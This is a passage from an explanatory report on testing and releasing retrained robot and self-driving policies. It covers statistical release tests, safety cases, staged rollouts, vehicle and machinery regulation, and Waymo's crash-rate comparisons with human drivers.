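$$2\mu N \ge mg,$$

where $mg$ is its weight. A one-kilogram carton weighs 9.8 newtons. If $\mu$ is 0.5 in the simulator, a grip of 12 newtons can hold up to 12 newtons, and the robot passes every time. If condensation lowers $\mu$ to 0.3 in the shop, the same grip can hold only 7.2 newtons and the robot drops the carton.

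Soft objects are harder to simulate, because a bag of rice changes shape as the fingers close and the cameras can't see most of the change. Choromanski and colleagues note that conventional physics simulators handle soft objects and liquids poorly. Their video model could handle more kinds of object, but it had trouble with contact, particularly with small objects, and in one case an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was holding another. A video can show the robot touching a hand, but not whether it pressed with 5 newtons or 200, so engineers have to measure force on a real machine.

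### What 118 successes out of 120 can show

The 96-robot policy packed phones successfully in 118 of 120 trials, a failure rate of 1.7%. The true rate could be quite different. For the top of a 95% interval, engineers find the failure rate $p$ at which two or fewer failures would happen only 2.5% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{120}{k}p^k(1-p)^{120-k}=0.025.$$

This gives 5.9%. The bottom of the interval is the rate at which two or more failures would happen 2.5% of the time, which is about 0.2%. If 96 robots each made 15 attempts an hour, the fleet could fail anywhere from about 3 to about 85 times an hour. The trials show that the policy usually packs a phone, but a manager deciding how many helpers to hire would want a narrower range.

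The interval also assumes the trials are independent. All 120 took place on two robots, so a quirk of one robot or its table could have affected 60 of them, and the interval is probably too narrow.

A test of 120 trials is almost worthless for measuring injury risk. If nobody got hurt, the company could say with 95% confidence only that the injury rate is below about 2.5% per attempt. At 1,440 attempts an hour, that still allows about 35 injuries an hour. Nobody would expect a rate that high, but that is because the robot is slow or weak, not because it packed 118 phones. Showing from experience alone that injuries are rare takes far more attempts than any release test can provide.

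### Comparing the old policy with the new one

A release decision usually depends on whether the new policy beats the one already in service. The fairest way to find out is to give both policies the same set-ups, with the same carton in the same place under the same lights, in random order, and with a scorer who doesn't know which policy is running. Suppose engineers do this 200 times:

| | New policy succeeds | New policy fails |
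|---|---|---|
| **Old policy succeeds** | 150 | 3 |
| **Old policy fails** | 11 | 36 |

The new policy succeeds in 80.5% of set-ups and the old one in 76.5%. If the engineers treated these as two unrelated groups of trials, they would see a gap at least this large in the new policy's favour about one time in six even if the policies were equally good. Comparing the two policies on each set-up gives much stronger evidence from the same trials. The 186 set-ups where both succeeded or both failed don't show which policy is better. Of the other 14, the new policy won 11. If the policies were equally good, each would win about half of these 14, and the chance of the new one winning 11 or more would be only about 3%.

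Even though the new policy did better on average, engineers should still watch the recordings of the three set-ups where only the old policy succeeded. If the new policy dropped a carton in all three, those failures may be acceptable given its better average. But if it squeezed a dummy's hand in one of them, the better average does not justify releasing it.

It is tempting to check the count after every trial and stop as soon as the new policy is ahead, but this approves many policies that are no better. A sequential test solves the problem with a rule that engineers set in advance. They start a score at 1, multiply it by 1.5 whenever only the new policy succeeds, and halve it whenever only the old one does. After $w$ wins and $l$ losses the score is

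$$E = 1.5^{w} \times 0.5^{l}.$$

If the engineers approve the new policy once $E$ reaches 20, a policy that is no better has at most a 5% chance of ever being approved, however often they check $E$. Eight straight wins are enough for approval. Eleven wins and three losses give 10.8, so the engineers would keep testing unless $E$ had already reached 20. They can stop early if the new policy is clearly better, but need more evidence if the improvement is slight.

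### A release test list

A shop-robot company could run the following tests on every candidate, with the old policy alongside for comparison:

1. *Fixed regression scenes.* Use the same few hundred shelf set-ups for every release, including dull ones. Someone has to explain each scene that the old policy passed and the new one fails.
2. *Every past incident.* Rebuild each one and run it from several starting positions. In one of the simulators that Gao and colleagues used, most models passed 23% to 41% of turns from some starts and failed them from others, so one clean pass proves little.
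3. *Tasks that the retraining didn't touch.* Retraining on narrow data can wipe out an old skill, as it did with stool assembly.
4. *People entering the workspace.* Use adult and child dummies and padded hands. Bring them in while the robot is reaching, gripping and carrying, and from behind displays as well as from the front.
5. *Deliberate faults.* Cover a camera, cut the network, freeze a joint reading and crash the policy's computer while the robot is holding a jar.

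Engineers shouldn't combine the results into one score. *We know how to build smarter robots* (Kolhar, 2026) describes a common method of risk analysis that multiplies ratings for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. A catastrophic failure rated 10, 1 and 1 gets the same score as a trivial one rated 1, 1 and 10. Waymo's criteria avoid this by assessing each bug partly by the worst outcome it could plausibly cause. Any hard contact between a robot and a dummy should block the release, no matter how many cartons the robot gets onto the shelf.

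Kolhar, who tests robots at Figure but writes in a personal capacity, adds two separate checks for robots that learn from corrections. One tests whether the robot notices that it is unsure, and the other tests whether the update incorporates the correction safely.

### How a test set wears out

Companies naturally want to train on the failures their tests uncover, but each time they do, the test becomes a worse guide to the failures they haven't found. Suppose a robot encounters 1,000 equally common awkward situations in shops, and its policy fails in 100 of them. The test set covers 100 of the situations and exposes 10 failures. The company retrains on those 10 and fixes them all, but the retraining fixes only 9 of the 90 failures outside the test. The failure rate on the test falls from 10% to zero, while the true rate across all 1,000 situations falls only from 10% to 8.1%.

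Gao and colleagues trained a driving model to recover from deliberate nudges at junctions. It then recovered from 23 of 27 nudges, compared with 14 for a version trained equally long without the new data. But it got no better at turns without nudges on any of their three benchmarks.

Using a test set to choose between models can make the winner's score misleadingly high, even if nobody trains on the test set. Suppose a company has 20 candidate policies, each with a true failure rate of 5%, and gives each of them 120 trials. There is about a 70% chance that at least one will succeed in 118 or more by luck. If the company chooses which policy to release by that score, it will think the policy is much better than it is. This kind of selection may partly explain why the driving models passed 64% of turns on benchmarks that their developers had reported or trained on, but 36% on the others.

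Engineers can use a robot's incident for both training and testing by putting the recording into training and building several variants of the scene for a locked test set. A separate team should hold that set, use it only for release decisions, and tell the developers whether the policy passed without showing them the scenes. The team should replace any scenes that leak with new ones from the random sample of field recordings. If a policy was chosen from a large number of candidates, it should go through new trials before release.

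### The safety case

Someone has to decide whether all these results show that the robot is safe. A safety case sets out the reasoning for that decision so that other people can challenge it. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) quotes the standard UL 4600, which requires a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment".

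Waymo's method claims, for each safety criterion, that the criterion is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the car meets it. A company can fail on either part. For example, it might fail on the first by proving that its robot drops fewer than one carton in a thousand when it should have measured whether the robot hits people. Waymo's template also has columns for the limits of the evidence and for counter-arguments.

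Those columns matter because people tend to write safety cases after the product exists and fill them with good news, a risk that Favarò and colleagues acknowledge. Waymo therefore assigns the writing to safety experts who didn't develop or run the tests. The testing company TÜV SÜD also spent several months auditing Waymo's safety programmes, according to Waymo (2025).

This small example of a safety case covers a wheeled robot that restocks groceries weighing up to 2 kilograms while customers are in the shop. The robot doesn't handle glass, knives or hot food. The main claim is that this release poses no unreasonable risk of injury to customers in the listed shops.

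| Claim | Argument | Evidence | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot can't hit anyone hard enough to injure them | A separate controller limits speed and force, whatever the policy requests | Force measurements at the arm, gripper and base while engineers command the worst movements they can devise | One reading above the limit, a new gripper or a heavier product |
| It stops when a customer comes within reach | A frozen person detector triggers the stop, and retraining doesn't change it | 300 staged approaches with adult and child dummies, and no missed stops | One missed stop, a new detector or a shop with blind corners |
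| It doesn't leave hazards behind | It places goods stably and keeps chemicals away from food | Placement trials for every type of product, inspected by shop staff | A new product line, or a customer's report of a fall or spill |
| It stays safe when something breaks | It can stop without falling, and its gripper holds on without power | Deliberate faults during every stage of the task | A dropped load, or a fault that the tests left out |
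| Retraining hasn't made it more dangerous | The new policy makes no more hard contacts than the old one | Paired trials in a shop that supplied no training data | Any new kind of contact, or a change to the policy after the tests |

The detector missed no one in 300 approaches, but that result rules out only miss rates above about 1%. At that rate, if 50 customers a day come within reach, the robot could still miss one every other day. The safety case therefore has to rest mainly on the force limit, which protects customers the detector misses. Without a written case, a manager might see "300 out of 300" and agree to raise the limit.

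When an event in the last column happens, the claim is no longer valid, and the company should stop the robot from doing the task until someone has repaired the argument. Waymo has sometimes blocked a release or restricted cars already in service because of a single event.

### What carries over to robots

Robot companies can copy most self-driving car testing practices unchanged. They can set targets before they see results, save scenes for regression tests, keep some tests hidden from developers, and have independent people write the safety case. UL 4600 covers autonomous products, and UL's *Applying Automotive AI Safety Lessons to Robotics and Automation* recommends safety cases and scenario tests for robots. UL sells such assessments, but a company can write a useful safety case without buying one.

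Robots need a different balance of these layers than cars do. Simulation can rank candidate policies and find dangerous scenes, but simulated success rates aren't yet reliable enough to approve a robot that handles soft or slippery things. Much of the testing that cars do in simulation therefore has to happen on the robot's closed course, which is a mock shop or kitchen. The 200 paired set-ups above require 400 attempts, which take about 27 robot-hours at 15 attempts an hour, so ten test robots could finish in under three hours. At that rate, a company can release a properly compared policy every day, but not every few minutes.

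Waymo's comparison with an alert human driver doesn't carry over to robots, because nobody has built an equivalent model of a careful shop worker. Force measurements and a day of paired trials may be enough for an arm that is bolted down behind a fence. A home robot needs to be tested with a much wider range of people, pets and objects. No mock kitchen can include everything that families leave on their counters, so the robot's safety case should depend as little as possible on the policy behaving well.

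## Releasing updates in stages and getting them approved

A retrained policy can pass every test and still fail in a shop unlike any in the tests. Car companies limit the damage by giving a new version to a few cars first. They usually start with cars that have a trained operator at the wheel, then driverless cars carrying employees, then a small share of the fleet or one city, and finally the whole fleet.

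Waymo moved its freeway service through these steps slowly. Employees in Phoenix began taking driverless freeway rides in January 2024, and the public could take them from November 2025. The closed-lane incidents began five months later. A small stage tends to reveal common faults but miss rare ones, and nearly two years of employee rides evidently included too few closed lanes, or too few confusing ones, to expose this fault.

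Releasing an update in stages is only useful if the company can also undo it. In October 2021 Tesla sent version 10.3 of its driver-assistance software to customers who had signed up to test it. Some cars began giving false collision warnings or braking for no reason, because two onboard chips had stopped communicating properly. Tesla cancelled the update for cars that hadn't installed it, returned others to version 10.2, and soon sent out a corrected version. It then filed a recall covering 11,704 vehicles. The rollback worked because Tesla knew which cars had the new version and still had a working older version to put back on them.

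### One model, one mistake everywhere

Suppose 1,000 shop workers each have a one-in-a-hundred chance of misreading the label on a new cleaning product and shelving it with the drinks. On a typical day, about ten will make that mistake. Now suppose 1,000 robots share one policy, and there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that training taught it to make the same mistake. The average is still ten, but usually no robot makes the mistake and occasionally all 1,000 do, so a shop manager can't prepare for this by looking at the average.

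The number of bad events before a company withdraws a faulty version is roughly

$$N \times a \times p \times t,$$

where $N$ is the number of robots running it, $a$ is attempts per robot per hour, $p$ is the chance of the fault in each attempt, and $t$ is the hours until somebody notices and acts. With 15 attempts an hour, a fault once in 2,000 attempts, and eight hours to react, 1,000 robots produce 60 bad events. Ten robots produce 0.6. Engineers can work on all four quantities, but $N$ is the easiest to change, since it costs only patience.

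AgiBot's four-hour trial had no such stages, because every new policy went straight to all 16 robots. Testing each version on a few robots first would have revealed little. If a new policy arrived every ten minutes, even all 16 robots, each making 15 attempts an hour, would complete only 40 attempts with each version. Forty attempts without a fault are compatible with a fault rate of about 7%. That risk is acceptable with an operator beside every robot and nobody else in the room, but taking it in a supermarket would be reckless.

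### Learning all day, releasing every two weeks

A company can learn quickly and still release carefully by using different robots for each. One group learns under supervision, away from the public, and can receive new policies every few minutes. Every two weeks, engineers freeze the best version and put it through the full release tests, and customers receive only frozen versions.

For a fleet of 1,000 robots, each working ten hours a day, the release could go as follows. The last column gives the rate at which a fault would have a 95% chance of occurring at least once during the stage.

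| Stage | Robots | Working days | Attempts | Faults likely to appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staffed robots at the company's own site | 10 | 1 | 1,500 | 1 in 500 |
| Customers' shops, with a company employee present | 10 | 4 | 6,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| One region | 100 | 4 | 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Whole fleet | 1,000 | Until the next release | 150,000 a day | Rarer ones |

Someone has to notice a fault when it appears, so the employees in the second stage matter as much as the attempts. If a fault occurs only in the 5% of shops with unusually low shelves, ten shops picked at random have a 60% chance of including none of them. The company should therefore pick shops that differ from one another, rather than picking them because their managers are friendly.

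The company should also write down the stop conditions before the release, because otherwise people can explain away a bad result as an unusual day. One hard contact with a person should stop the release. For lesser problems, the company can set a limit on the number of interventions. If operators normally intervene in 2% of attempts, ten robots making a total of 1,500 attempts a day should need about 30 interventions. A limit of 45 would then cause a false stop on fewer than one day in a hundred, provided the interventions are independent of each other.

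Rollback is harder for a fleet that learns. Restoring last week's policy doesn't remove the faulty policy's recordings from the training data, so the next version may learn the fault again. Engineers need to set aside all the data the bad version produced until they have checked it. A rollback also doesn't fix any shelves that were stacked badly, so somebody has to inspect them.

A fix for a dangerous fault shouldn't wait two weeks. The company can put it through the same tests with shorter stages, and keep the affected task switched off until the fix is in place.

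### What a vehicle maker must record

Vehicle law already covers much of this bookkeeping. UN Regulation 156 sets rules for software updates to cars, lorries, trailers and tractors. The EU published it in its official journal, where the Spanish version is titled *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (Diario Oficial de la Unión Europea, 2021). According to *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, by Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, the rules began to apply in the EU in July 2022 to new vehicle types whose makers send out updates that affect approved characteristics.

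The regulation defines software as digital data and instructions, so the weights of a neural network fall within it, and a retrained model is a software update like any other. For each update the maker has to record:

- its purpose, and the systems it may affect
- the exact configuration before and after, with a checksum or similar means of proving which software is installed
- the vehicles due to receive it, and whether their last known hardware and software are compatible with it
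- whether it affects anything an authority has approved, and whether the maker sought approval
- confirmation that it passed verification and validation.

A maker that broadcast a new driving model every few minutes with no test in between could not truthfully complete the last item.

Robot companies should keep the same record and, because their policies are retrained, add the version each policy was built from, the recordings used to train it, and its test results. If customers report leaking cartons a week after an update, staff can find every robot that ran the version responsible and every later version built from it.

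The regulation requires a vehicle to be able to restore the previous version of its software, or reach a safe state, after a wireless update fails or is interrupted. This doesn't cover an update that installs correctly but makes the vehicle drive badly, which is the more likely problem with a retrained model. A robot company needs to be able to roll back in both cases.

A vehicle may install an update only when it has enough power to finish, including power for a possible recovery, and is in a state where installing is safe. Under the same rule, a biped should be sitting down with empty hands and a charged battery before it installs an update.

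### When an update needs new approval

An authority approves a vehicle type rather than each car, and an update can change a car in ways the authority never reviewed. Under Regulation 156, the authority addresses this partly by certifying the maker's process for updates. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the authority can check the process at any time and withdraw the certificate.

The maker decides whether each update affects an approval by considering whether it adds or alters functions and whether the old test results still cover the vehicle. ICAT's *Interpretation manual for AIS 190* (2024), Indian guidance adapted from the UN's own, lets the maker send an update without contacting the authority if it doesn't affect approved systems, as with a simple bug fix. If the update may affect them, the maker must seek an extension or a new certification. Officials later audit a sample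 of the records to check whether the maker judged correctly.

Relying on old test results after an update works well for ordinary software, where an engineer can often point to the lines that changed and the functions that use them. Retraining can alter every weight in a model, and a small fix for traffic cones might change how the car treats cyclists. Usually, nobody knows whether the old results still apply until somebody runs the tests again.

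The EU's rules for driverless vehicles build on Regulation 156. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires each automated driving system (ADS) to carry an identification number for the software relevant to its approval. When the system logs an event such as a collision, the log must show which software was running. A maker may also obtain a separate approval to distinguish software for cars already on the road from software for new ones.

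So far the EU has let makers register at most 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type a year under its small-series scheme. The 2026 amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), adds the technical requirements the Commission needs before it can lift that cap for automated valet parking, in which cars park themselves. The maker must declare the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect, and testers then place an object of that size around the car, behind bends and on ramps. The operating manual must include a process for assessing planned changes to the operational design domain (ODD).

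Robot makers could borrow the practice of declaring the smallest object their system can detect. If a maker states that its person detector can pick up a toddler's hand at one metre, an inspector can use a dummy hand to check in an afternoon whether that is still true after an update.

### The new UN regulation and the Dutch proposal

UN Regulation 185, which the UN's vehicle-rules forum, WP.29, approved in June 2026, would go further towards judging the company. It covers automated driving systems as a whole. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, one of the main duties of makers is to have an audited safety management system, meaning the organisation and procedures they use to manage risk over the driving system's whole life. They must also show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human.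 According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, the drafters rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on fixed pass-or-fail tests.

The regulation is still a draft and isn't yet in force. UN News expected it to enter into force in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, opened a six-month period for objections. The regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the countries in the 1958 vehicle agreement object by the end of January 2027. If adopted, it enters into force the same day, except in countries that have objected or given notice that they won't yet apply it.

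The United States belongs to a different 1998 agreement, for which WP.29 prepared a parallel text. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member is expected to start a national process to adopt some or all of such a text, and must give notice if it decides it can't. The text therefore places no new duty on American companies so far.

Neither text settles how much a model may change before someone must review it again. GlobalAutoRegs lists "system updates and thresholds" among the topics for further work. It also summarises an October 2026 proposal from the Netherlands, under which makers would run an audited "AI management system" covering data, model development, testing, change control and monitoring in operation. Authorities would then need neither special test procedures for AI nor to reapprove the model after each update. The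 proposal is a presentation to a working group and has no legal force.

The same month, Japan raised concerns about the single AI models that some companies now use for the entire driving task, from camera image to steering. It pointed out that such models make decisions nobody can easily inspect, that their behaviour can be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. Japan was not discussing this approach, but an auditor who reviews a company's change control will have the same trouble, because the company may not know what it changed.

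### California's permits

California sets conditions on a company's operations. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced rules, adopted on 28 April 2026, that require staged release. A company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy commercially. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, and the company must submit a safety case.

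Fifty thousand miles is a modest requirement, since Waymo's 4,000 cars would meet it by driving 12.5 miles each. Driving that far without a serious injury is still consistent with a true rate as high as about one every 17,000 miles. The mileage requirement can screen out very unsafe systems, but the safety case has to provide the remaining evidence that a system is safe.

A company that has the permit needs a modified one to make certain changes to its operations. The law firm Covington counts seven kinds of change, ranging from the level of automation to the days on which the cars operate. A modification brings further mileage and document requirements, so the firm advises companies to allow time for it when they plan technical changes.

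The power that the DMV used to take Waymo off freeways also lets it limit fleet size, speed and the weather in which the cars drive. Targeted limits like these make it easier for officials to act early. If officials can only shut down a whole service, they will hesitate to do so over a few incidents in which nobody got hurt.

### What binds a robot maker

None of these vehicle rules applies to a robot in a shop. In Europe the main law is the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Approval works differently here, because most makers assess their own machines, declare that they meet the requirements and attach the CE mark.

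The regulation addresses machines that keep learning. The maker's risk assessment has to include hazards it can foresee from the machine's intended evolution. A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The machine must also log each version of safety software uploaded to it and keep that record for five years after the upload.

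Under the strictest rule, the maker needs an outside body to assess any self-evolving, machine-learning system that performs a safety function, such as detecting people to stop the arm. A policy that only decides how to grip a milk carton performs no safety function, provided a separate controller protects people. It is less clear whether a detector counts as "self-evolving" if the maker trained it once and then froze it. The rule gives makers a good legal reason, as well as an engineering one, to keep learning out of the safety controller.

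A change made after sale counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk. Dealing with that hazard or risk must also require either new protective devices that alter the safety controls or extra measures for stability or strength. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties.

The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk AI. A provider needs a new assessment if a change alters the system's intended purpose, or if it affects compliance and wasn't planned for in the original assessment. For systems that keep learning, Article 43(4) exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider set out in advance in its technical file. Article 15(4) requires the developer to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. The drafters plainly weren't thinking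 of a robot that copies its own hurried reaches, though a lawyer could argue that the rule covers it.

The 2026 amendments delayed these duties for AI inside products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. They were also meant to move requirements into machinery law to spare machinery makers two overlapping sets of AI rules, so these articles might not bind robot makers directly. The delay doesn't change when the Machinery Regulation applies.

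Makers would normally look to technical standards for how to meet such broad requirements. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, fills this role for industrial robots. One part covers the robot and the other covers the complete installation, including the gripper, the goods and the people nearby, but neither offers a method for deciding whether a retrained policy is still safe. The gap is wider for bipeds. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a French news site's summary of a trade-magazine guide, reported in September that ISO 25785-1 was still unpublished and had no announced date. The new edition of ISO 13482, for service robots, was awaiting final approval. Sárosi's *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025) reviewed 121 studies and also found that standards lag behind the technology.

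The United States has no federal approval scheme for humanoids. Employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised serious hazards, but the workplace safety agency has no standard specific to robots. Le Fil Robotique reports that Agility's chief executive, whose company would have to follow any binding rules, has urged American policymakers to favour voluntary, industry-led standards instead. In China, Shanghai issued voluntary governance guidelines for humanoids in 2024, and a national framework followed in 2026. The framework outlines standards still to be written, including some for safety and ethics. Neither document includes a procedure for approving a retrained policy.

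### A grasping policy retrained overnight

The wheeled robot from the earlier safety case shelves groceries of up to 2 kilograms and isn't meant to handle glass. A computer in the shop's back room retrains the robot's grasping policy overnight on the day's recordings. In the morning the robot grips faster, stacks cartons two deep, and can lift glass jars it used to drop. Is it still the product the maker assessed?

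Much depends on whether the maker planned the overnight retraining. The change was foreseen if the maker's technical file describes the retraining, the data it uses, the limits on the result and the tests that follow. A vague line about the robot improving with use shouldn't be enough, because nobody could have assessed the risks from that description. If the shop's own contractor set up the retraining, the maker didn't plan it, and the contractor may have become a manufacturer without realizing it.

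Engineers should next check whether the retraining changed anything that protects people. They can do this in seconds by comparing the checksums of the person detector and the safety controller with those in the version record.

Learning to handle glass jars doesn't extend the robot's permitted use, so the software should keep the robot away from glass until the maker has assessed what happens when a jar breaks beside a customer.

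The hardest question, which comes from Regulation 156, is whether old test results still apply. Here only some do. The engineers measured the arm's force while commanding the worst movements they could devise, so those results cover the faster grip too. But they ran the placement trials with the old policy, which stacked cartons one deep, so nobody has tested whether the back carton falls when a customer pulls out the front one.

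| What changed overnight | Still the same product under EU machinery law? | Before the shop opens |
|---|---|---|
| Grip and stacking, as the maker planned | Probably, if the maker's risk assessment covered such changes | Repeat the placement trials or restore the old policy |
| The robot can now lift glass | Yes, but using it for glass falls outside its assessed use | Block glass in software |
| The person detector | Doubtful, because a safety function changed, and an outside body may have to assess it | Restore the old detector |
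| The policy, retrained by a contractor without the maker | No, if the change adds a risk that needs new protective measures | Restore the maker's last released version |

In the first row, the robot may comply with the law and still be unsafe. A falling carton is a new hazard, but fixing it might need only another round of training and no new guard, so the change that caused it may not count as substantial. A company that checks only whether it needs a new assessment will miss the hazard.

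The shop also can't finish testing the new policy by morning. The 200 paired comparisons described earlier take about 27 robot-hours, and the shop has one robot and one night. The new policy therefore shouldn't run among customers that day, whatever its legal status. The maker can collect the recordings and use them for the next frozen release.

### Approving a process or approving each version

Approving a company's process for updating its robots would avoid the delays of approving each version. If an authority took three months to review each version, a company could release only four a year, and each known fault would stay in service for months. Companies would also combine more changes into each release, making releases harder to test and undo. It also isn't obvious what an official would learn from examining another set of weights. A company's practices for testing updates, releasing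 them in stages and rolling them back last longer than any single model and are easier to inspect. American medical-device law already lets makers of AI devices get a plan for future changes approved in advance and then make those changes without a new application.

A good process can still release a bad model, as Waymo's did with its June fix for closed lanes. Process approval also lets the maker decide which of its own changes matter, and it saves money by deciding that none do. Audits catch only some of these misjudgements. If a company releases an update every working day, 250 a year, and wrongly classes five as harmless, an auditor who checks 20 at random has about a one-in-three chance of seeing any of the five, and may do so months after its release.

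Retraining makes the objection stronger because it can damage behavior that seems unrelated to the intended change. A reviewer reading the change request would have no reason to check that behavior.

The disagreement is about whether the tests inside the process would catch a dangerous change. If they would, having an official approve each version mostly adds delay, but if they wouldn't, accidents will still happen even when the process is audited and well documented. That suggests regulating two parts of the robot differently. Regulators could approve a process for updating the task policy, so long as the policy stays within fixed limits on force, speed, objects and places, and passes hidden tests held by an outside body. They should approve each version of anything that enforces those limits, including the person detector. Those parts should change rarely, so the reviews needn't slow down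 learning. The Dutch proposal would be more convincing if it included this division and let officials restrict a fleet as quickly as California can.

### How much of this robots can use

Staged release, stop conditions and version records carry over to robots unchanged. If anything, they matter more for robots, because a policy can spread through a robot fleet within a minute and most countries have no authority that checks how it behaves after release. Robot companies can adopt the record-keeping in Regulation 156 now, before any law requires it.

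Self-driving car permits need changes to work for robots. A minimum mileage makes no sense for a robot that stocks shelves, so regulators would instead have to set a minimum number of attempts for each task and type of site. Targeted restrictions are easier to adapt. They would limit which tasks a robot does, which objects it handles and how much force it uses, rather than how fast and in what weather a car drives.

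Vehicle type approval transfers least well to robots that retrain. It assumes that machines of one type behave alike, but robots that retrain at each customer's site soon behave differently from one another. That may be tolerable in a fenced cell, because the fence protects people equally from every version. In homes, the company should keep all its customers on one frozen version, so that when one robot has a problem, it knows which others could have the same one.

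## Measuring harm in service and checking that a fix worked

Once a new version is running on the whole fleet, the company has to measure how often its machines hurt people. If the version was meant to prevent a particular harm, the company also has to check that it did. In November 2025, Waymo finished correcting how its cars behave around school buses. A year later, federal investigators were still asking whether the correction had worked.

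### Turning crashes into a rate

A harm rate is the number of harmful events divided by exposure, such as miles driven. To judge the rate, people need a benchmark. Waymo uses the rate at which human drivers have the same kind of crash over the same distance, and publishes the comparison on its safety data page. Most of the work in such a comparison is making the human and Waymo data comparable.

A comparison of self-driving cars with human drivers has to count the same events for both. Waymo must report any contact that causes damage, even a scratch. In 41% of its reported collisions (excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists), both vehicles' speeds changed by less than one mile an hour. Few people call the police over a scratch, so Waymo concentrates on crashes that injured someone or set off an airbag, which police records cover much better.

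NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the human rate by 0.68 to account for them. With this correction, human drivers have 3.91 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.71 is 82% lower. Without it, the human rate would be 2.66, and Waymo's would be 73% lower. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

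The human figures count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive a million miles and then hit each other, each has had one crash in a million miles. Counting one crash in two million miles would halve the human rate and make Waymo look worse than it is.

Place matters too. Human drivers have 7.25 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 2.42 in Los Angeles. A fair benchmark therefore weights each city's human rate $b_i$ by the miles $m_i$ that Waymo drove there:

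$$b = \frac{\sum_i m_i b_i}{\sum_i m_i}.$$

This gives the 3.91 above for Waymo's five metropolitan areas. Waymo makes a similar adjustment within each city because its cars spend more time in some districts than in others.

### What Waymo's record shows

By the end of March 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 220.6 million miles in those five areas without a driver. The table compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts follow from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The intervals leave out uncertainty in the human rate, so they are slightly too narrow.

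| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 50 | 94% | 83% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 66 | 371 | 82% | 77% to 86% |
| Any injury | 156 | 863 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 6 | 81 | 93% | 84% to 97% |

Waymo updated these figures in September to cover 270 million miles, up to the end of June. The reductions hardly changed, at 82% for injury crashes and 95% for serious ones. Waymo concludes that at least 841 people avoided an injury, but without the correction for unreported crashes, the figure would be about 510. The lower figure is certainly too low because police miss some injury crashes, but Waymo acknowledges that the national estimate of how many they miss may not fit every city.

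A peer-reviewed Waymo study of 56.7 million miles divided crashes into 11 types. In Waymo's summary, the biggest reduction in injury crashes was 96%, at junctions. Newer data show a smaller reduction for rear-end collisions. Waymo's cars had 73 rear-end injury crashes where human drivers would have had 139, a reduction of 48%. Rear-end collisions make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

### Objections to the record

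Hawkins (2026) reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. One worry is that the company is evaluating its own safety. Waymo replies that journals have reviewed its methods and that anyone can repeat the analysis using the public crash reports it lists. However, the analysis still relies on Waymo's own count of the miles driven.

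Waymo also needs police reports to classify serious injuries, and it marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. The total includes only three serious crashes, so if three unknowns also turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 94% to 88%.

Another objection is that the benchmark averages all human driving, including by people who are drunk, tired or texting. Waymo answers that it wants to measure its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody has good figures for how many miles sober, attentive people drive. The average driver is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, but a sober parent choosing between a robotaxi and the family car needs a stricter one.

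The comparison between Waymo's driving and human driving also has gaps. Crashes are more common late at night, but the traffic figures behind the benchmark are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for the hour. According to Quartz (2026), analysts have pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The benchmark also leaves out freeways, so it is little help in judging the danger in closed freeway lanes.

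Hundreds of millions of miles can be enough for a comparison with the trillions that Americans drive each year because, as Waymo rightly points out, the size of the larger group hardly matters. If 30% of pupils fail an exam, a class of 20 with only one failure has done better than chance would explain, whether the comparison group is a district of 1,000 pupils or a state of 100,000.

A more serious problem is that these crash rates pool 220 million miles driven on many versions of the software, and the average can hide one bad release. The school bus fault appeared with a single release but did not show up in the crash rates, because the cars passed the buses without hitting anyone.

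### The rule of three

Separating the record by version leaves few harmful events for each version, and often none. A clean record still gives an upper limit on the rate of harm. If harm happens at a constant rate $\lambda$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ units of exposure is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The upper limit is the rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

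By the statistical rule of three, a company that has gone $n$ miles, hours or attempts without an event can be 95% confident that the event's true rate is below $3/n$.

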